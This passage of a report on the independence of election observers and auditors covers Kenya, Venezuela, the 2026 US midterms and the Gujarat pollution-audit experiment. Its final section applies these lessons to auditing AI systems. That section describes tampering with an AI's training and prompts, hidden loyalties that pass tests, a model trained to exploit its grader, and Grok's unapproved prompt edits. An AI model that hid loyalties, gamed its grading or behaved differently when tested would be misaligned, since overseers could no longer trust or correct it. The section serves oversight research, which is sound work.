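The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and only 14% supported the ruling party, so the results mostly describe opposition supporters. These are the people most likely to protest if their side loses to the government, but some participants were given a scenario in which the opposition won.

A more serious limitation is that the group given the split verdict received one fewer condemnation as well as one more approval. Some of the effect may have come from the absence of the second critical report, and a government cannot remove a critical report just by inviting a friendly mission.

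Özkaraca and Pratt avoided this problem by keeping the critical report and adding a favourable one. In January and February 2026 they asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Without any observers' report, participants rated the election's integrity at 5.1 out of 10 on average. The rating fell by about two points when observers said the election had not been free and fair, whether they came from the EU or the African Union.

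Some participants then read that the government had rejected the criticism and pointed to a favourable report by the East African Community. Bush and her colleagues have classed this regional organisation, which includes Kenya, as low-quality. On average, the second report did not raise the rating or make people less willing to protest. Supporters of the imaginary president became more confident in the election and opponents became less confident, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

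Other participants read a direct attack on the critical observers, in which the president accused them of using biased sources and told them to respect Kenya's sovereignty. The attack did not raise the rating either, and it made participants slightly more willing to protest.

The favourable report may have failed in Kenya because the government quoted it, which would make people suspicious, whereas in the Turkish survey the missions gave their verdicts themselves. Kenyans also have long experience of disputed elections, including the one their Supreme Court annulled in 2017. The two experiments do not settle how a real public would react, since neither reproduced weeks of one-sided television coverage.

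American officials were easier to sway. Özkaraca and Pratt recruited 205 current and former foreign policy officials through LinkedIn and had them take part in a simulated National Security Council meeting about the same Kenyan dispute. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points on a 100-point scale. Attacking the observers restored about 8 of those points, roughly a third, and the East African Community's report restored a similar amount.

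Neither gain was statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.06 for the attack and 0.09 for the favourable report). Only about 2% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and more of the participants had worked in defence than in diplomacy or aid.

An attack on the observers raised the officials' opinion of the election but made them less willing to continue American aid to Kenya. The favourable report did not reduce their willingness to continue aid, and in conversations after the meeting it made them more likely to give uncertainty as a reason for holding back. A cheating government that depends on foreign money would therefore do better to quote a friendly mission than to attack a critical one.

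In a real dispute, officials would have more time to find out who the friendly observers were. In just one meeting, the US ambassador in Phnom Penh persuaded two of the four American legislators not to take part.

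## Venezuela in 2024 and the United States in 2026: the host's power over access

A government can keep out a strict observer that it cannot win over or counter with friendly ones. Venezuela turned away the EU's mission in 2024 but admitted two much smaller teams. The United States did not invite the OSCE in 2026.

### Seventeen observers in Venezuela

In October 2023 Nicolás Maduro's government and the Venezuelan opposition signed the Barbados Accords, an agreement on the terms of the next presidential election. Under the accords, the government would invite observers from the EU, the United Nations and the Carter Center. Maduro had good reason to sign, because the United States eased its oil sanctions a day later. Washington let most of that relief lapse in April 2024, after the authorities kept the opposition's first choice of candidate, María Corina Machado, off the ballot.

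The National Electoral Council (CNE) had invited the EU, the UN and the Carter Center in March. On 28 May its president, Elvis Amoroso, cancelled the EU's invitation, citing the EU's sanctions on Venezuela. The EU had sent more than 100 observers to regional elections in 2021, so its mission would probably have been far larger than the other two. The UN sent a panel of four experts, who were due to report privately to the secretary general. Of the three, only the Carter Center was still going to observe the election and publish a verdict.

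The Carter Center had insisted on written terms for its mission. *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes a memorandum of 9 May in which the CNE guaranteed that the mission could observe freely and speak publicly about its conclusions. Seventeen experts and observers arrived on 29 June and worked from Caracas and three other cities. On election day, 28 July, six teams visited 68 of about 30,000 polling stations and watched the count at seven. The Center acknowledged that so few stations might not be representative of the country.

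Voting went fairly smoothly where the teams were. Just after midnight the CNE announced that, with 80% of votes counted, Maduro had 51.2% and his main challenger, Edmundo González, had 44.2%. It did not publish results for individual polling stations, saying hackers had made that impossible. The Center immediately asked for those results, and on 30 July it withdrew its staff because of the security situation and the CNE's refusal to release them.

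That night the Carter Center declared from Atlanta that the election "cannot be considered democratic". It said it could not verify the declared result and that withholding the polling station figures seriously breached electoral principles, but it did not say that González had won. It also listed abuses from the preceding months, including arbitrary decisions on who could stand, obstacles that kept most Venezuelans abroad from registering, and harassment of people who supplied the opposition's campaign.

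### The tally sheets

Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet, or *acta*, at each station when voting ends. The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela* explains that the law entitles party witnesses to official copies. González's supporters collected and photographed these copies and began posting them online within hours of the vote. The sheets came from 81.7% of stations and showed him with about 67% of the vote.

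The opposition obviously had an interest in the result, and it may have found it easier to collect sheets where it was strong. But this cannot rescue Maduro's victory. If stations were of similar size and González had received no votes at all at the missing ones, he would still have had

0.817 × 67 = 54.7%

of the national vote. To push him below half, the missing stations would have needed to hold more than a quarter of all votes and give him none of them. The opposition did not need the careful sampling of a parallel vote tabulation, because its collection was so large that only forgery could explain the gap.

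Several pieces of evidence count against forgery. The UN panel examined a small sample of the sheets and found all the expected security features, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *UN and Carter Center condemn lack of transparency*. Turnout on the sheets was 60%, almost the same as the 59% the CNE reported. At all seven counts the Carter Center watched, party witnesses signed the sheets and received their copies. The CNE had its own paper copies from every station and could have exposed a forgery by publishing a few thousand.

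By February 2025 the Carter Center had gone further than it did in July. Its final report said the tally sheets showed a clear victory for González, and bne IntelliNews' *Carter Center's final report backs claims of opposition win* (2025) quotes the Center's reference to the "apparent falsification of data".

### Why the Carter Center condemned its host

The Center needed the CNE's permission to enter Venezuela, but once its observers arrived, the CNE had little left to offer them. Maduro's government did not pay the mission or choose its members, and none of them could expect a job from it, whereas politicians in PACE could expect one from Azerbaijan. The Center has observed 124 elections in 43 countries, so it could continue its work without access to Venezuela. Endorsing a result that nobody could check would have damaged its reputation with donors and other hosts. The Center also withdrew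 its staff before speaking, which made retaliation harder.

The kind of cheating also mattered. Kelley found that monitors condemn open fraud around polling day more readily than earlier abuses, and announcing a winner without any station results is very open fraud. If the CNE had quickly published invented figures for every station, a mission that had watched seven counts could not have disproved them from its own notes and would have had to choose between the CNE's documents and the opposition's. The Center had gone ahead with its mission after Machado's exclusion and stayed despite the arrests of party activists. Its final report still described the election as competitive, in the sense that voters had a clear choice on polling day.

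Maduro's government may have expected a gentler assessment from the Center, which had worked in Venezuela since 1998 and in 2004 had accepted Hugo Chávez's victory in a recall referendum that the opposition called fraudulent. A team of 17 also looked unlikely to uncover much. If the government reasoned this way, it overlooked the party witnesses, who provided most of the proof of what had happened.

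The invitation made the Carter Center's criticism harder to dismiss. ABC News' *Carter Center unable to verify Venezuela election results* called the Center's statement perhaps the harshest rebuke so far, because it came from one of the few outside groups the government had invited. Robles (2024), in *Venezuelan election denounced by international monitoring group*, described the Center as the only independent observer at the polls.

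### The government's reply, and what followed

The CNE stood by its claim of a cyberattack but offered no evidence. Even a real attack on its website would not have stopped it from releasing the paper sheets or handing out the figures on a disk. The CNE also cancelled three post-election audits that could have tested the claim. In August the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, which Maduro's allies controlled, upheld his victory without publishing the results from each polling station.

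The Center's verdict changed very little inside Venezuela. González went into exile in September 2024, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. The CNE had still not published the results by polling station when the Center's final report came out that February. Maduro left office only in January 2026, when American forces captured him in a raid. Power passed to his vice-president.

The Center's verdict made it easier for foreign governments to reject the result, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the tally sheets, which anyone could read online. The sheets would have existed without the Center, but it confirmed, as a party with no stake in the outcome, that the system that produced them worked and that witnesses received copies.

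### The commitment the United States made in 1990

In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, the United States and the other members of what is now the OSCE agreed that observers can improve an election, and that each country would therefore invite them from other members. The commitment is political, so no court can enforce it. It applies to national elections "to the extent permitted by law", which matters in the United States because the individual states run the voting.

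American governments of both parties honoured it for more than two decades. ODIHR and the OSCE PA observed 12 federal elections from 2002 onwards, six of them midterms, including the 2018 midterm in Donald Trump's first term. Before an earlier midterm, a State Department spokesman welcomed the observers, saying "We believe in transparency", according to NBC Boston's *State Department on Election Fairness*.

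International observers never had full access to US elections. In 2018 ODIHR found that 12 states restricted them on election day and that the authorities in one state prevented observation altogether. In 2020 the OAS could send teams only to states that allow foreign observers. The Fulcrum's *The New Fight Over Election Observation*, an opinion article by the consultant Anna Hansen, counts 17 states that legally bar them. Hansen's count and ODIHR's may define a restriction differently, so they are not good evidence that access had worsened. Hansen adds that officials in several states refused to meet ODIHR's observers in 2024 because they were worried about foreign interference.

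ODIHR considers these state restrictions contrary to OSCE commitments, despite the qualification in the Copenhagen Document. One of its 31 recommendations after the 2024 election was to guarantee access for international and non-partisan observers. Overall, ODIHR's *USA 2024 general elections* called the election well run and said candidates could campaign freely across the country, but it also found that repeated, unfounded claims of fraud had damaged public trust.

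### No invitation in 2026

For a long time the administration said nothing. ODIHR normally publishes its needs assessment months before an American election, but in mid-September 2026 it was still waiting for an invitation, according to *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades* (Cohen, 2026), an article in Democracy Docket, a voting rights news site founded by a Democratic lawyer. An invitation at that point would have come too late for ODIHR to prepare a full mission for 3 November.

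On 23 September ODIHR (2026) and the OSCE PA confirmed that they had not been invited. They called the decision not to invite them regrettable and "not in line" with the Copenhagen commitment. ODIHR's director, Maria Telalian, said that observation was not a judgement on a country or its institutions. Both bodies could do no more than object and say they were ready to return for future elections.

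The administration gave two reasons in October for excluding OSCE observers. A State Department official said that the OSCE should focus its "limited resources" on elections where it could have "the greatest impact" (Hindustan Times, *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*, 2026). A week later, a White House spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, said that no nation had done more for representative government and that American elections would be "administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens" (Heilprin, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*, 2026).

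The argument about resources would be reasonable if it came from ODIHR, which has a small budget and may well do more good with an observer in Bishkek than with one in Boston. But ODIHR already adjusts for this by sending smaller missions where people trust the polling, and most of its recent missions to the United States were limited ones. The administration could have issued an invitation and let ODIHR decide how many people to send. The administration was also helping to create the shortage. CP24's *Europe security body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026) reports that the administration had urged the OSCE to shrink its budget.

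Bis's argument about citizens is harder to answer in principle, because a country may reasonably prefer to supervise its own elections. But it conflicts with the promise the United States made in 1990 and with its habit of sending observers to other countries' elections. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Condemns Unprecedented Move to Block International Observers* (2026), Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled observing elections in Georgia in 2012 and in Bosnia in 2022. She wanted the United States to meet the standards it expects of other democracies, and warned that the refusal could undermine public trust.

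Eric Bjornlund, the head of Democracy International, told Cohen that the administration seemed to be trying to sow confusion about whether the elections would be credible. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) said that the decision added to fears of serious human rights problems around the vote.

Another possible explanation is that the administration dislikes the OSCE. In December 2025 a senior State Department official threatened that the United States would leave unless the organisation cut its budget, stopped "dictating national social policy" and engaged more with Russia. A government with those complaints might refuse to invite observers without giving much thought to the midterms.

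### Who watched instead

Citizen observers could work where state law allowed. *USA* (2026), by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports that the Carter Center and the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Foundation recruited and trained volunteers in Michigan to watch polling stations and counting centres. The Carter Center had avoided American elections until 2020, when it observed Georgia's presidential recount.

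In 2026 the Justice Department sent about 1,000 monitors across all 50 states, its largest election monitoring operation ever. It has monitored elections for decades, usually in places with a history of racial discrimination. Walker (2026), in *Here’s what you need to know about Department of Justice election monitors*, calls the deployment normal in some ways but not others. CIVICUS reports that the monitors were to go mostly to Democratic strongholds, and that the stated reason was election security. After civil rights groups went to court, the department declared that it would not use federal law enforcement or immigration agents as monitors. Some states planned to keep the monitors at a distance from polling stations.

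Federal monitors can help against local abuses because the county officials they watch have no authority over them. But they answer to the president, whose party was defending its majorities in Congress, so they could not replace ODIHR as a check on the federal government. Nobody outside the administration could choose them or vouch for them.

Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, reported small glitches and few major problems on polling day. Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, found much the same. The Trump administration had threatened for months to prosecute election officials, send agents to the polls and seize voting machines. The Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate.

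### Russia and Belarus

Many news outlets reported in their headlines that the United States had joined Russia and Belarus, which accurately describes the act. In 2021, Russia capped the size of ODIHR's mission, so ODIHR cancelled it. Russia sent no invitation in 2024 or 2026. According to Hansen, Belarus has not invited ODIHR since 2020. All three governments signed the same commitment, and ODIHR has criticised each of them for breaking it.

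In *Trump Declines OSCE Election Observers for the First Time in 24 Years* (2026), the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated as mostly true the claim that the United States had joined only Russia and Belarus in refusing OSCE observers, but called it misleading to suggest that American elections were now comparable to theirs. That seems right. The governments of Russia and Belarus also control the count and do not let serious opponents win national power, whereas in the United States thousands of local officials count the votes, and the president's party lost.

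The comparison with Russia and Belarus can also be too favourable to the United States. Those two governments had an obvious grievance when they refused ODIHR, because it had repeatedly condemned their elections, whereas it had just called the American election well run.

Russia has also created a replacement observer organization. In April 2026 it hosted more than 150 delegates from over 60 countries to found the International Association for Political and Electoral Expertise, which Russia's foreign ministry and electoral commission back. Moscow invited the new body to observe Russia's parliamentary election that September, Hansen reports, but the United States did nothing comparable at home.

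Other governments have kept ODIHR out without refusing it outright. Tajikistan delayed accreditation in 2025 until ODIHR cancelled its mission. Georgia sent an invitation less than a month before its local elections that year, which ODIHR said was too late for credible observation. Such governments can tell their voters that they invited observers who chose not to come.

### Does a refusal still look like guilt?

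Hyde's signalling theory holds that refusing observers is costly because outsiders take it as a sign of cheating. For this to work, a government with nothing to hide must rarely refuse. An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a government plans to steal an election, and that a government with such a plan would refuse observers 90% of the time. If honest governments refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a planned theft to

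0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%.

Now suppose this government dislikes international organisations so much that it would refuse observers 80% of the time even if it meant to hold a fair vote. The same refusal then raises the chance only to 11%.

Kelley's reaction to the American decision fits the second case. She told Cohen that it was alarming but unsurprising, given the administration's attitude to international bodies, and that it "doesn't send any new signals". Bjornlund did treat the refusal as further evidence of bad faith, so it did some harm to the administration's reputation, but the people who drew the harshest conclusions mostly distrusted the administration already.

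The election is weak evidence about who was right. The administration's party lost both chambers, so it plainly didn't steal them, which counts against anyone who took the refusal as proof of planned fraud. But the loss doesn't rule out that the administration wanted to interfere, because state officials and courts stood in its way. ODIHR would also have examined more than polling day, and a smooth vote doesn't resolve complaints about redistricting. Several states had redrawn their congressional districts for partisan advantage before the election, and Cohen's site reported that over 10% of Americans now lived in a different district.

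Suspicion of cheating also has to carry a penalty to make governments invite observers. Hyde's reluctant hosts risked losing aid, loans or membership of international organisations. The United States gives aid and does not need it, so nobody could punish it in that way. Russia and Belarus are already under heavy Western sanctions and have little more to lose by refusing. The theory is strongest for governments that need something from democracies, and it predicts little about these three.

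Venezuela needed sanctions relief, and it behaved more as the theory predicts. It agreed to observers when American sanctions relief was on offer, then cancelled the largest mission after most of that relief had ended. The timing may be a coincidence, since Amoroso blamed European sanctions rather than American ones. By keeping the Carter Center, the government avoided appearing to refuse everyone, but the Center then publicly condemned the election. Another ruler who plans to falsify a result might conclude that Maduro should have refused all three missions.

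The American refusal could make that choice easier. If a few more established democracies stop inviting observers for reasons unrelated to fraud, refusing them will be weaker evidence of fraud when other governments do the same. An autocrat who wants to keep ODIHR out can already make Bis's statement about his own country.

### Cuts to the money

Observers can also lose access because they cannot afford the trip. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in March 2025 that the government was cancelling 83% of programmes at USAID, its foreign aid agency. Hansen reports that the cuts affected the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that has observed elections for decades, and the Carter Center. The OSCE faces similar pressure because it needs American consent to pass its common budget.

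American politicians and diplomats have partly filled the gap. Hansen cites three examples: the House Intelligence Committee led a bipartisan mission to Honduras in November 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno observed Colombia's 2026 election while making clear which side he preferred, and the US embassy in Peru sent its own observers around the country for a tense runoff. She argues that these trips fall short of the 2005 Declaration of Principles, which calls for impartial observers who cover the whole process. Some of the visitors may have reported honestly, but a senator who has picked a side can't replace a mission that spends a month in the country.

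The Carter Center could condemn Maduro partly because his government did not pay for its mission. The Center still has to raise money for each mission, and a donor government that loses interest can prevent one as effectively as a host that refuses visas to observers.

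## Gujarat's pollution auditors: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Nobody has the authority to assign observers to governments at random, so it is hard to test whether election missions would be more honest if someone else chose and paid them. The question is easier to test in pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors.

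### Readings just under the limit

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). The safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years running, and GPCB could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

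But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. GPCB considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that GPCB never followed them up.

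The readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in factory smoke, looked suspicious. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories were within it, and 73% of factories had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The readings could still have been accurate, because factories may have spent just enough on pollution control to pass, or officials may have set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet.

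To check the auditors' readings, the researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Only 19% of the colleges' particulate readings fell just under the limit, and 59% were above it. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. This suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing figure without measuring, even at factories that would have passed easily. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings met the legal standard, compared with about 85% of the auditors'.

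### Four changes to the audit

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

Under the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it could not replace. They paid the auditor from a common fund instead of letting the factory pay. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.

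The engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors they checked. If an auditor invented the figures for ten factories, and each had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that the colleges would visit at least one was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

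In the second year the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy, which they scored by how far each auditor's reported readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor who fell from the top group to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees per audit, almost three-quarters of what factories usually paid for an audit under the ordinary system.

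By the end of the second year, false reports had become much rarer:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit** | 19% | 14% |
| **Excess of passes in audits over back-checks, all pollutants** | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The excess of passes, a measure of false reporting, fell by about 80%. Some auditors were evidently still inventing particulate readings, since far more of the auditors' readings than the colleges' fell just under the limit.

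Audit firms could work under both systems at once, and 15 of the 34 did so in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the reformed system, so any tendency of better auditors to volunteer for that system does not explain the result. In Gujarat, at least, auditors who had been misreporting could do much better when their incentives changed, although other researchers had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

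About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed group than at those in the ordinary group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants, but the original article found no clear fall in air pollution on its own. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group also affect the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

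The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. GPCB's penalties help explain this, since factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. GPCB threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

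### Which change did the work?

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers introduced the first three together and added pay for accuracy for the whole reformed group a year later, because they had too few factories to test each change separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors would still want a reputation for leniency without random assignment, even if someone checked their work. If there were no back-checks, they could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

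Taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the usual price. An auditor who considered only the fee would therefore have made more money by continuing to cheat, which supports the point about back-checks.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The pollution they reported at factories in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers had also just reallocated the auditors and shown them how accurate their first-year readings had been, which could explain part of the rise. The back-checks may also have improved accuracy. Late in the second year, auditors reported more accurately at factories under the ordinary system if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients in that system.

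The regulator's support is a more serious limit on what the experiment can show about election monitors. GPCB helped design the reform and officially notified the factories that the new rules applied to them. It was also willing to punish them, and had cut off utilities to about one in ten in the year before the study. The experiment tested the reform under an authority that wanted accurate reports and could act on them, so it doesn't show what would happen under one that preferred not to know. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

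### Adoption across Gujarat, and then India

According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, GPCB approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. 3ie credits the reform to the court's involvement, public pressure over pollution, and agreement even among industry and the auditors that the old system was failing. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015 so that officials cannot choose them either. Factories pay a fixed fee, and academic auditors recheck some of the work. Esther Duflo said in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the state was adopting "key components" of the tested system.

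J-PAL lists the accuracy bonus among the reforms the researchers tested but doesn't say specifically whether GPCB adopted it. However, ATIRA, one of Gujarat's auditors, says that the number of clients GPCB assigns depends partly on an auditor's quality and integrity. That could reward accuracy much as a bonus would, but it also gives GPCB more influence over auditors' incomes. Random assignment seems to have lasted, since Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that GPCB planned to allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21.

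The blogger gulzar05 (2017) doubted that such a reform would work well on a large scale, because polluting industries would resist it or capture the regulator, and most state governments cared more about growth and jobs than about pollution. A later review by India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), gives some support to these doubts. CAG examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19 for power stations, refineries and other industrial plants. According to its *Other important issues*, only six reports calculated total air emissions, five of them incorrectly, and GPCB did not raise the missing figures with the auditors. Some readings did not match GPCB's own inspections. The reports were also not public, so outsiders could not check them for errors or for another cluster of readings just under the limit.

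This suggests that GPCB was making poor use of the audits. It does not show that the auditors had gone back to lying, because readings can differ for innocent reasons and 26 reports are a small sample. The state had abolished 223 GPCB posts in 2018 while the board's work was growing quickly. CAG's figures imply that GPCB analysed about 2.1 pollution samples for every permit in 2007–08 and only 0.8 in 2019–20.

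India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. They also let a company commission an audit itself, but do not explain how this fits with random assignment. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's normally prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said audits were now mandatory for companies with environmental permits.

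The experiment has also influenced people outside pollution control. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI systems, cites it in arguing that companies should not choose or pay their own auditors.

### Would the same changes work for election observers?

ODIHR already applies part of the first remedy, because the host government cannot choose the mission's members. ODIHR could go further by drawing its analysts at random from a qualified pool, but it would then sometimes send people who did not know the country or speak its language. Duflo and colleagues saw a similar problem in financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggested longer assignments there.

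Random assignment within ODIHR would not stop a government from turning to friendlier organisations, as Azerbaijan did when it welcomed dozens of their missions. To prevent that, an outside body would have to list credible organisations and decide which of them observed each election, and the host would have to agree not to invite any others.

ODIHR is also paid from a common fund, the OSCE budget, but any member state can hold up that budget, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not block the fund that paid its auditor. Donors could protect ODIHR by paying several years' money in advance into a fund that no single government could freeze. With a similar fund for non-governmental missions, the Carter Center would not have to find new donors for each election.

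Back-checks would be the most useful addition. A second pair of observers could visit a random sample of the same polling stations without the first pair knowing. This could expose a pair who invent a consistent story, which ODIHR's statistician cannot do by looking for contradictions within observers' forms. The comparison would be rougher than in Gujarat, because a factory is usually still producing the same pollutants ten days later, while stuffing a ballot box may take only minutes and leave nothing for the second pair to see. Counting is easier to check because it leaves a results sheet. Missions could also publish their forms, with names removed, so that outside researchers could test whether the evidence supported the verdict.

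Paying for accuracy would be much harder in election observation, because nobody can measure the fairness of a campaign the way the colleges could measure a factory's emissions. If ODIHR rewarded observers for agreeing with each other, they might copy their colleagues, and if it rewarded them for finding fraud, they might exaggerate. It could more safely consider the quality of people's past reports when choosing observers for later missions.

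The main obstacle to assigning election observers at random is that the host government is sovereign. A factory that refused an audit risked closure. Even so, between a quarter and a little over a third of the factories in each group filed no report in each year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. No regulator can shut down a government for refusing observers. If a random draw produced a strict mission, a host that planned to cheat could refuse it visas, cut the number of observers, as Azerbaijan did to ODIHR in 2015, or withdraw from the scheme.

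Lenders and aid donors come closest to having GPCB's power, because they could make some of their money conditional on a government accepting whichever mission the draw selected. This would work only if the government needed the money and the donors were willing to withhold it after a bad report. Since donors may prefer a mild verdict, someone else should run the draw.

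## Could outside auditors of an AI's instruction channel stay independent?

The leading AI companies now let in some outside evaluators, but only voluntarily and on terms the companies themselves negotiate. So far these evaluators have mostly studied whether a model is dangerous. Auditors of the instruction channel would have the narrower task of checking whether people's decisions about an AI reached it unaltered.

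### Five places to tamper

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on each other's suggestions. The organisers decided whom to invite and which suggestions to remove or merge. They then wrote the popular ones into a set of rules, trained a small experimental model on those rules and published the results. There is no sign that they manipulated anything, but a dishonest organiser could have changed the outcome at any of these steps. A company can also change an AI's behaviour after training by adding text to every conversation.

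| Step | How someone could tamper | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting input** | Invite mostly people who agree, or add fake participants | The invitation list, the response rates, and a sample of participants whom the auditor contacts directly |
| **Combining it** | Discard or reweight inconvenient answers | A recount from the original answers, by a method the company published beforehand |
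| **Writing the rules** | Reword a decision, or add a secret exception | Every draft, who changed it, and which decision each rule comes from |
| **Training** | Reward answers that break the rules | The training data, the instructions for grading answers, the records of each run and the finished model |
| **Prompts and later changes** | Add an instruction that users cannot see | The live prompt, the log of changes and who approved them |

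Small choices about which answers to count can change the result when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about what an AI may do, and 520 support a rule while 480 oppose it. If the company discards 50 of the supporters' answers as spam, the rule loses by 470 to 480. An auditor can't notice this from the totals alone and needs the original answers to recount them and read the 50 that were discarded.

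Training is the hardest step to inspect. A developer typically has the model produce many answers, grades them against the written rules, and adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. Whoever controls the grading therefore has more influence than whoever wrote the rules. They can leave the published rules unchanged while rewarding something else, and nobody can read the finished model like a document because it consists of billions of numbers.

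In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a company's leaders or a rogue employee could train a hidden loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests while secretly serving them. If the company then used it to help build the next model, the loyalty could pass to the new model.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of the access an auditor would need to find a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The experiment covered only one model, and a real tamperer would try harder to cover the traces,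 but it suggests that ordinary testing from outside is a poor way to find such a loyalty.

### Grok's prompt in May 2025

Tampering with a prompt is much easier than tampering with training. On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the hidden text that precedes each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new instruction required a specific answer on a political topic, and whoever added it had bypassed the company's review process.

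xAI did not name the person. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so some people suspected that he was involved, but nobody outside the company could confirm it or rule it out. An auditor with access to the change log and login records could have reported whose account made the change, whether anyone approved it, and how long it lasted. An auditor might also have prevented it. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed another employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After that, an auditor would presumably have asked why one employee could still change the prompt alone.

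Users noticed the May change quickly because it was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South African politics, it might have lasted for months. Detection also depends on how often an auditor checks. If a change lasts 12 hours, an auditor who compares the live prompt with the approved one at a random moment each week has about a 7% chance of catching it (half a day out of seven). A program that makes the same comparison every hour will always catch it.

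xAI promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publication helps only if it covers everything the bot receives. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI blamed an update to other code, which had brought old instructions back into use. In the same month the programmer Simon Willison showed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contentious question, although he found no instruction in its prompt to do so. The cause may have been something the model picked up in training, which no amount of reading prompts would reveal.

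### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

No company has yet invited outsiders to audit its whole instruction channel. The closest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic set out its terms for such evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). By then it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

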